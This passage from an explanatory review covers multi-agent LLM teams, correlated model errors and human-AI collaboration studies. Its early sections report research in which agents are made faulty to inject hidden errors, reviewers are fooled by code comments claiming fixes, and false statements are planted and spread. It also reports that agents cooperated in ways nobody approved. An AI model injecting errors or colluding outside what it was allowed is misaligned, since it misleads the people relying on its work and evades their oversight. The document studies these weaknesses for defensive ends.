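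Checking caught errors. Teams that had a coordinator or discussed their work made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than a single agent, while independent agents made 4.6% more. Agents with a coordinator also forgot earlier information less often. But these teams completed about as many tasks as a single agent, presumably because checking used budget that a single agent could use on the task.

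More channels for checking can also create new problems. Failures such as misunderstood messages and conflicts over who does what occurred at a rate of 1.8% in teams with a coordinator, 3.2% in teams that held discussions and 12.4% in teams with both.

### Teams with a faulty member

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, tested what happens to a team of agents when one member is faulty all the time. In some runs they rewrote an agent's instructions so that it did its usual job but added errors that were hard to spot. In others they altered its messages directly, by default changing a fifth of the lines or sentences in each. The other agents didn't know about the fault.

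The researchers tested six systems on programming, arithmetic, translation and judging texts:

- In a chain, where each agent passes its work to the next, performance fell by 23.7%.
- When all the agents talked to each other as equals, it fell by 10.5%.
- When a higher-level agent compared the work of others that discussed the task, it fell by 5.5%.

A chain does badly because later agents receive only one version of the work. A higher-level agent usually receives several versions and can reject one that differs from the rest. The structures ranked the same for both models and both ways of adding errors. The sizes of the drops are less certain, because the paper's conclusion gives 12.1% and 9.2% for the most resilient structure, and only two systems represent each structure.

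The team's overseer is also a weak point. In a simulated software company, the programming score was 26.8 with a faulty programmer and 22.0 with a faulty product manager, whose instructions the others followed.

Huang, Zhou and colleagues then tried two remedies on a chain of agents that write programs. They told every agent to challenge the work it received, and they added an inspector that read and corrected every message. The chain solved 76.2% of the problems without a faulty agent and 43.3% when one agent's instructions made it faulty. Using both remedies raised that to 75.0%, recovering 96.4% of the loss. They did not test a faulty inspector, which could do a lot of damage because it can rewrite every message.

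Reviewers were also easy to mislead. In all six systems, agents could accept code they would otherwise have rejected if a comment in the code claimed that the bug was fixed. Adding errors sometimes improved the result, because an obvious mistake could lead another agent to ask for a correction, and the rewrite also fixed a mistake that had been there from the start.

These tests used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are now old, and newer work covers other kinds of fault. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) disturbs the messages between agents rather than the agents, compares each disturbed run with a matching normal one, and looks for silent failures. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) provides 275 run records from five systems, covering ten types of fault, to test whether diagnostic tools can identify a fault and find where it started. These projects measure different things, so their results don't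 directly update the three percentages above.

For *From Spark to Fire* (2026), researchers planted a false statement in the first agent's instructions and counted how many agents in the team had adopted it after each message. In a chain, the number rose one step at a time. In a more connected team, an agent may hear the same error from several others, and each repetition makes it more likely to adopt it. For example, if an agent had a hypothetical 30% chance of believing each colleague that repeats the error, it would have a 1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66% chance of adopting it after hearing it from three. All three reports come from the same source, even though they seem to confirm each other independently.

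METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that agents being tested in July 2026 cooperated in ways nobody had approved. Agents that cooperate can therefore spread wrong goals as well as false information.

### Why a second model is a weak check

A reviewer is useful only if it is right where the author was wrong. Suppose two agents are each wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of cases. If the second agent also errs in 60% of the cases where the first one does, both are wrong in 0.1 × 0.6 = 6% of cases. The second agent is still wrong 10% of the time overall, but it misses six times as many of the first one's errors. This is a common-cause failure in which the shared flaw is in what the models have learned.

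Two agents that are both wrong may still give different answers, which would warn a person that something needs checking. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often they give the same wrong answer instead, using published answers to multiple-choice questions. In one collection, 71 models had answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In another collection, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

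The 60% that Kim, Garg and colleagues measured is how often two wrong answers match, while the 60% assumed in the worked example is how often the second agent errs when the first one does. The two rates multiply, so if both agents are wrong in 6% of cases and give the same answer in 60% of those, they agree on a wrong answer in 3.6% of all cases. If their errors were independent and each agent chose at random among three wrong options, they would do so in only 0.33%.

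Models from the same company made more similar errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Choosing the two best models may therefore give a team less diversity than choosing two mediocre ones, although the better pair will still make fewer errors.

Some of the agreement comes from the questions rather than the models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) points out that an especially tempting wrong option will attract almost any model. The paper measures how often two models give the same wrong answer, as a share of the cases in which at least one of them is wrong. In the worked example, that share is 3.6/14 ≈ 26% with correlated errors and 0.33/19 ≈ 2% with independent ones. The paper then compares the share with the one expected from how tempting each question's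 wrong options are. The comparison helps to show whether two models are unusually alike, but a team that has to answer questions with tempting wrong options will suffer from the shared errors either way.

Adding many more models doesn't solve the problem. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models in the study got wrong. Even if every model were wrong 80% of the time, independent errors would produce only about three such questions. Mistakes in the answer key may account for some of the 160, but are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

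Voting can do worse than a single good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model alone was right on 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, which the paper takes as a sign that the group knew the answers. This seems too generous, because if 15 models guessed at random on questions with four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time.

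The problem also affects how developers measure quality, since many use one language model to judge others. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have made the same mistake. Judges also underrated models more accurate than themselves. A team that uses a model as its reviewer can expect similar mistakes.

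A person with separate information is often a better second check, though people's errors aren't independent either, as Knight and Leveson's programmers showed. Checks that don't rely on anyone's judgement can help more. In the faulty-agent tests, broken syntax hardly affected a team that ran its code through a compiler. But a compiler can't tell whether the program does what the user wanted, which often only the user knows.

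### Whether agents ask people

How much an agent gains by asking the user a question depends on what the instructions left out. *AM-Bench* (2026) estimates how much better agents would do if they received the information they asked for. The estimated share of work completed rose by 15.4 percentage points when the goal was missing or ambiguous, and by 8.0 points when background information was. With the background information, agents also needed less computation because they no longer had to search for it or guess.

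When the instructions left out or blurred a constraint, such as a spending limit, completed work rose by only 1.2 points, and compliance with the constraints rose by 4.5 points. An agent can book a flight without knowing the budget, so nothing forces it to stop and ask. These failures are probably the hardest for an agent to notice, and the user may discover them only when the bill arrives.

An agent can ask too many questions. *Asking What Matters* (2026) studied an agent that could question a simulated user before starting a programming task. The study used 700 tasks with incomplete instructions to identify which kinds of missing information affected the result most, and which questions a user could answer. It found that extra questions can waste the user's effort, and that the irrelevant answers they produce offset whatever the agent learns.

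Recent benchmarks test whether agents ask at the right times. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) describes two of them. LHAW contains 285 versions of long tasks, each missing some information, and models varied widely in their strategies for asking about it. HiL-Bench penalises agents for asking too much and for failing to consult a person when they should.

Training can improve an agent's judgement about when to ask. *CLEAT* (2026) trained agents to weigh the value of a question, and they asked about 85.6% of the vague instructions in a standard test. Across both vague and clear instructions, they were right about whether to ask in 83.95% of cases. If the test contained equal numbers of each, the agents asked needlessly about roughly 18% of the clear ones. Other methods with similar rates of asking differed considerably in how well they judged when to ask, so the number of questions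 alone is a poor measure of an agent's judgement.

Usage data mostly show only how often an agent asks. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports this for Claude Code, the company's programming agent, in about 500,000 sessions. On the most complex goals, Claude Code asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns, and people interrupted it in 7.1%. It asked more than twice as often on these goals as on the simplest ones.

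When Claude Code stopped by itself, it did so most often to offer a choice between approaches (35%), followed by gathering diagnostic information (21%) and clarifying a vague request (13%). When it offered a choice, it could often have picked a reasonable approach without help, so not all of these stops are evidence that it recognised a gap in its instructions.

Anthropic was measuring its own product, and its figures don't measure how often the agent should have asked but didn't. The interruptions give a rough idea, since people interrupted most often to supply missing technical context (32% of cases). If that share also holds for the most complex goals, people supplied missing context in about 2% of turns on those goals. The true rate could be much higher, because people can supply missing context only if they are watching and notice that the agent needs it.

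## Whether human-machine teams do better than either alone

Asking a person for help is worthwhile only if the person improves the result. A human-machine team can do better than people alone but worse than the machine alone. In one experiment on detecting fake hotel reviews, people working by themselves were right 55% of the time, and an AI system was right 73% of the time. People who saw the system's prediction before deciding were right 69% of the time.

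*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) discusses this experiment and distinguishes two standards. A team achieves "human augmentation" if it does better than the person alone, and "synergy", or complementarity, only if it does better than both the person alone and the AI alone.

The first standard makes sense when the law or safety rules require a person to decide, because the machine can't do the job alone. The second makes sense when an organisation is free to choose, because it could use the better partner alone. The severity of errors matters as well as their number. Suppose a machine makes ten errors in 1,000 cases, nine that do one unit of harm each and one that does 100, for a total of 109. A team that makes 20 one-unit errors in the same cases does 20 units of harm, although it is wrong twice as often.

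### The 2024 meta-analysis

Vaccaro and colleagues searched three databases for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They included studies that measured how well people alone, an AI system alone and the two together did the same task, and that reported enough detail to calculate the differences. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified, providing 370 comparisons from 106 experiments.

To pool results from different tasks, the researchers used Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of −0.23 means the team scored about 2.3 points lower.

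| Comparison | Average g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against the person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better partner | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| – when the task was to decide | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| – when the task was to create something | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| – when the person was stronger alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| – when the machine was stronger alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

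On average, teams easily met the first standard but not the second. The difference between decision tasks and creative tasks is statistically significant (p = 0.006), but the gain for creative tasks is estimated from only 34 comparisons and could be zero. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work includes routine parts, such as filling in the details of a picture, that people can leave to the machine. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the machine each made the whole decision, and the person then usually chose the final answer.

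Which partner was stronger mattered even more. The researchers who ran the hotel experiment also had people identify birds, using the same interface and an equally accurate AI system. Alone, people were right 81% of the time and the system 73%. Together, they were right 90% of the time. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine. They did not test this, but if true it would matter a great deal, because people had the final say in more than 95% of the systems.

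### Objections to pooling the studies

The studies cover tasks from classifying images to writing code, so their average may not describe any real team. Sampling error doesn't account for about 98% of the variation in the comparisons with the better partner, and Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that much of this variation remains unexplained. The average is good evidence that adding a person doesn't always help, but a hospital couldn't use it to predict how its own doctors would do with a machine's help.

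The selection also excludes tasks that one partner can't do at all. CoBot-2 could not press a lift button, so the trips it made with people's help would not count, even though that help was clearly useful. The results therefore apply mainly to help with decisions and much less to physical help.

Publication bias is a weaker objection. If journals prefer studies in which teams succeed, the true loss against the better partner would be larger than the published one. However, researchers may exaggerate the loss by using the higher of the two partners' measured scores as the baseline. If a person and a machine are equally good and each measured score has a standard error of 3 points, the higher score will be about 1.7 points too high on average. This matters little when one partner is much better.

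Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-analysed the same 74 studies in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. They object that most of the experiments gave people little chance to learn when to trust the machine. A typical study had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on the right answers. Only ten studies gave such feedback in any condition.

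With feedback, the average g against the better partner was 0.12, compared with −0.17 without it, though both could be zero. The contrast was larger when the machine also explained its answers:

| Studies with explanations | Comparisons | Average g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 24 | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| Without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

This makes sense because an explanation can sound convincing even when it is wrong, and people need to see outcomes to find out. But none of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so the ones that provided it may have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues also looked at three studies with data on individual cases and found that participants learned to follow a better-performing machine only when they had informative signals.

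Berger and colleagues cite an argument by Hullman and colleagues that some experiments don't give participants enough information for even a perfectly rational person to find the right answer. A poor result in such an experiment isn't evidence that people are bad at using advice.

### Newer reviews

The 2024 analysis mostly covers older kinds of AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the analysis found no overall effect in either direction among its studies from 2022 and 2023. Newer systems might therefore have eliminated the loss.

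In a second meta-analysis, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026, *AutoAnalysis*) used AI agents to find and read experiments in which people worked with generative AI, such as language models. The agents extracted 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. The results suggest that teams do better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better partner alone (g = −0.35, with an interval from −0.52 to −0.18). Without eight outlying experiments, the shortfall against the better partner shrinks to 0.20.

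Only 171 of the comparisons, from 54 experiments, included the machine alone, so more than 90% of the data can't show whether teams met the second standard. Smaller experiments also found larger gains over people alone, which suggests the 0.53 may be too high.

Teams that divided the work into separate parts did better by both standards. In the 2024 analysis, only three experiments assigned parts in advance, too few to show a clear effect. Explanations were also associated with larger gains over people alone in the 2026 analysis, but had no significant effect in the 2024 analysis. All these patterns are exploratory, and the researchers did not correct for the number of patterns they tested.

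Using AI agents adds another uncertainty. An agent built on another company's model rechecked 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the decisions based on abstracts and 83% of those based on full papers, and found no incorrect means, standard deviations or sample sizes. The researchers checked a similar number of papers themselves. They acknowledge that models from different families may make similar errors, as the studies of correlated errors in the previous section suggest.

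In medicine, too, clinicians working with a language model did not always do better than the model alone, according to *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The clinicians' documentation improved, but about 26–36% of it still contained factual errors. Three studies that measured time found no overall saving.

Several other recent reviews mainly repeat the 2024 result, so they add little independent evidence. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) calls the result a "performance paradox" and attributes it to people misjudging how far to trust the machine. A team's score can easily fall between those of its two members, so the result is not really a paradox.

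### When deferring to a person pays

In most of these experiments, the person decided when to follow the machine. In deferral, the machine instead decides some cases itself and passes the rest to a person.

Suppose a machine is right 90% of the time, but only 60% of the time on the fifth of cases it finds hardest. It must then be right on 97.5% of the others, since 0.8 × 97.5% + 0.2 × 60% = 90%. If it passes the hard cases to a person who gets 80% of them right, the team is right

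0.8 × 97.5% + 0.2 × 80% = 94%

of the time. If the person gets only 60% of them right, the team stays at 90%.

To find the general condition, let q be the share of cases that the machine passes on. On those cases, the person is right with probability h and the machine with probability m. On the rest, the probabilities are H for the person and M for the machine. The team's accuracy is (1 − q)M + qh, so

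team − machine alone = q(h − m),

team − person alone = (1 − q)(M − H).

The team does better than both partners only if h > m and M > H. In other words, the person must be better on the cases the machine passes on, and the machine must be better on those it keeps. The person's overall accuracy doesn't decide the matter:

| Person on the hard fifth | Person on the rest | Person alone | Machine alone | Team |
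|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85% | 84% | 90% | 94% |
| 60% | 85% | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| 80% | 99% | 95.2% | 90% | 94% |

In the first row, the person is weaker than the machine overall but improves the result. The losses that the meta-analyses found when the machine was stronger are therefore not inevitable. In the last row, the team does better than the machine alone, but the results would be better still if the person decided everything.

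The situation in the second row may be common, because people and machines often find the same cases hard. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that their judgements may be correlated because both rely on the same literature, data or conventional assumptions.

The machine must also recognise its hard cases. Suppose it hands over the same number of cases as before, but half of them are easy and half of the hard cases stay with the machine. With the person from the first row, the team's accuracy is only 90.75%. If the machine chose cases at random, accuracy would drop to 88.8%, which is worse than never asking. Even with perfect recognition, the person has to handle 200 cases out of 1,000 for the team to get 40 more right than the machine would alone.

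### How the gain disappears

The calculation assumes that the person judges each hard case independently of the machine. People who over-rely on the machine accept its suggestion without looking for more information. If the person in the example does this for half of the hard cases, accuracy on those cases falls from 80% to 70%, and the team's accuracy falls to 92%. If the person always accepts the suggestion, the team is right 90% of the time, the same as the machine alone, but with extra work.

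One remedy is to hide the machine's suggestion until the person has answered. But people can also rely on machines too little. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a study in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own judgement, which may lead a radiologist to count the same shadow on a scan twice, once from their own reading and once from the machine's.

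People can also lose skill. A person who sees only a fifth of the cases gets less practice and may forget what an ordinary case looks like. If this lowers their accuracy on hard cases from 80% to 70%, the team's accuracy falls by 2 percentage points, which is half of its gain. Giving the person some easy cases might prevent this. With the person from the first row, passing on an extra 5% of all cases, all of them easy, would lower the team's accuracy by about 0.6 points. Vaccaro and colleagues caution in the 2026 analysis that their pooled estimates don't establish how working with AI affects skill retention.

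Time matters most when the machine is moving. Suppose the machine stops acting on every case it passes on, and a late takeover always counts as a failure. If the person takes over in time in only half of the hard cases and gets 80% of those right, 40% of the hard cases end well. The team's overall accuracy is then 86%, below the 90% the machine would have achieved alone. Deferral helps only if the person takes over in time in more than three-quarters of the hard cases, because at three-quarters the team gets 0.75 × 80% = 60% of them right, the same as the machine alone. A machine that can stop safely and wait avoids much of this problem.

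### CSIRO's 16 search missions

Robinson and colleagues analysed 16 search missions by Team CSIRO Data61, which used real robots and came second in the Subterranean Challenge. The missions lasted ten hours in all. Four were hour-long runs in natural caves in Queensland, each with an operator. The robots and operators found 16 of 44 objects. The operators drove robots by remote control for less than 4% of the time, which suggested that the robots might manage alone.

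The researchers then ran twelve half-hour missions at an outdoor test site, in which three or four ground robots searched for 16 objects. In six of them, an operator could drive a robot, give it a destination or mark areas as priorities. In the other six, the robots explored by themselves, and the operator only started them and confirmed what they found. Somebody had to check the robots' reports because their detectors raised so many false alarms.

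| | With an operator | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Objects found (of 96) | 90 | 81 |
| Distance travelled by all robots | 9.45 km | 8.32 km |
| Ground covered | 17,714 m² | 15,937 m² |
| Safety events | 2 | 3 |
| Average time to first detection | 2 min 24 s | 3 min 2 s |
| Average time from detection to review | 1 min 43 s | 1 min 8 s |
| Average time from review to scoring | 1 min 41 s | 31 s |

With an operator, the robots travelled about 14% further and covered about 11% more ground. Robinson and colleagues give slightly lower percentages because they divide by the average of the two conditions. The robots had one safety event per 563 minutes of robot time with an operator and one per 371 without, but this difference means little because a single extra event would have made the counts equal.

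The advantage in objects found came mostly from one pair of missions:

| Matched missions | Found with an operator | Found without |
|---|---|---|
| Course 1, first pair | 15 | 15 |
| Course 1, second pair | 16 | 13 |
| Course 2, first pair | 14 | 7 |
| Course 2, second pair | 14 | 14 |
| Course 3, first pair | 15 | 14 |
| Course 3, second pair | 16 | 16 |

The last column adds up to 79 instead of 81, probably because the published total includes two objects that the robots found too late to score. In the mission with only seven finds, the robots got stuck in the area before a narrow gap created by an obstacle. An operator said that driving a robot through, or setting a couple of waypoints, would probably have solved the problem. Without that pair, the totals are 76 and 72 out of 80.

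In routine conditions, the robots did about as well alone. On the third course, teams with and without an operator covered the same amount of ground, and in one pair the robots without an operator found all 16 objects about four minutes sooner. This fits the deferral condition, since an operator helps mainly where the robots would otherwise get stuck.

Operators responded more slowly to the robots' finds when they were also directing the search. They took 35 seconds longer on average to review a detection, and another 70 seconds longer to submit it. In a real rescue, that could delay help for a survivor. The comparison probably exaggerates the delay, because operators always directed the search in the first mission. By the second, they had already searched the same course and might have recognised the objects. Nobody had told the operators to minimise this delay either.

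Both operators were experts who had each done about 100 runs, so a novice might add less or even do harm. They rated the missions they directed as significantly more demanding. One described an earlier cave run in which operators took over because they didn't trust the robots, and made them roll over and damage their hardware. Another operator admitted wanting to intervene more often when in a bad mood.

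The study also can't show whether the team met the stricter standard, because nobody searched the course without autonomous robots. A person driving every robot by hand would probably do worse, since the operators said they couldn't pay attention to anything else while driving one. Most studies of AI advice, by contrast, test the person alone but not the machine alone.

### What a machine must offer its partner

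The CSIRO operators could help only if they noticed a problem, understood what the robots were about to do and had a way to change it. In the 2014 article on coactive design, Johnson and colleagues turn these needs into three requirements, which apply to both people and machines:

- **Observability.** Each partner can see the relevant parts of the other's state and situation.
- **Predictability.** Each can anticipate what the other will do well enough to plan around it.
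- **Directability.** Each can influence what the other does.

The CSIRO missions involved both hard and soft interdependence. The operator's help was nearly essential at the narrow gap, but on an easy course it mostly saved time.

The interviews with the CSIRO operators illustrate all three requirements. One operator could not tell that a robot's motor had failed until they checked on it and saw that it hadn't moved. In another mission, the same operator expected the robots' chosen route to take too long, but the robots covered the area quickly. Operators also had several ways to direct the robots. They spent about 70% of mission time guiding robots that otherwise ran themselves. This left them more attention for other work than driving the robots directly would have.

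Watching the robots work alone seems to have helped the operators predict their behaviour. Afterwards, the operators reported more trust in the robots and said they would intervene less. More trust is useful only if the robots are reliable, though, and the operators still found some of the robots' behaviour hard to understand. A new operator could watch missions on both easy and difficult courses to learn where the robots usually need help.

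These observations fit the theory, but they come from two experts and don't test it directly. The three requirements also tend to change together. The learned alerts on the Spot robot, for example, signaled to operators when to look and probably also when directing the robot would help, so the benefit can't be credited to observability alone.

Other evidence is mixed. Explanations, which should make a machine easier to observe and predict, had no significant effect in the 2024 meta-analysis. In the re-analysis, they were associated with better results only when people also received feedback. The guide robot described earlier got no extra help when it stated its intentions, although this should also have made it more predictable. A direct test would give the same operators fault warnings in some missions, a display of the robots' plans in others, and both or neither in the rest, while leaving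 the controls unchanged.
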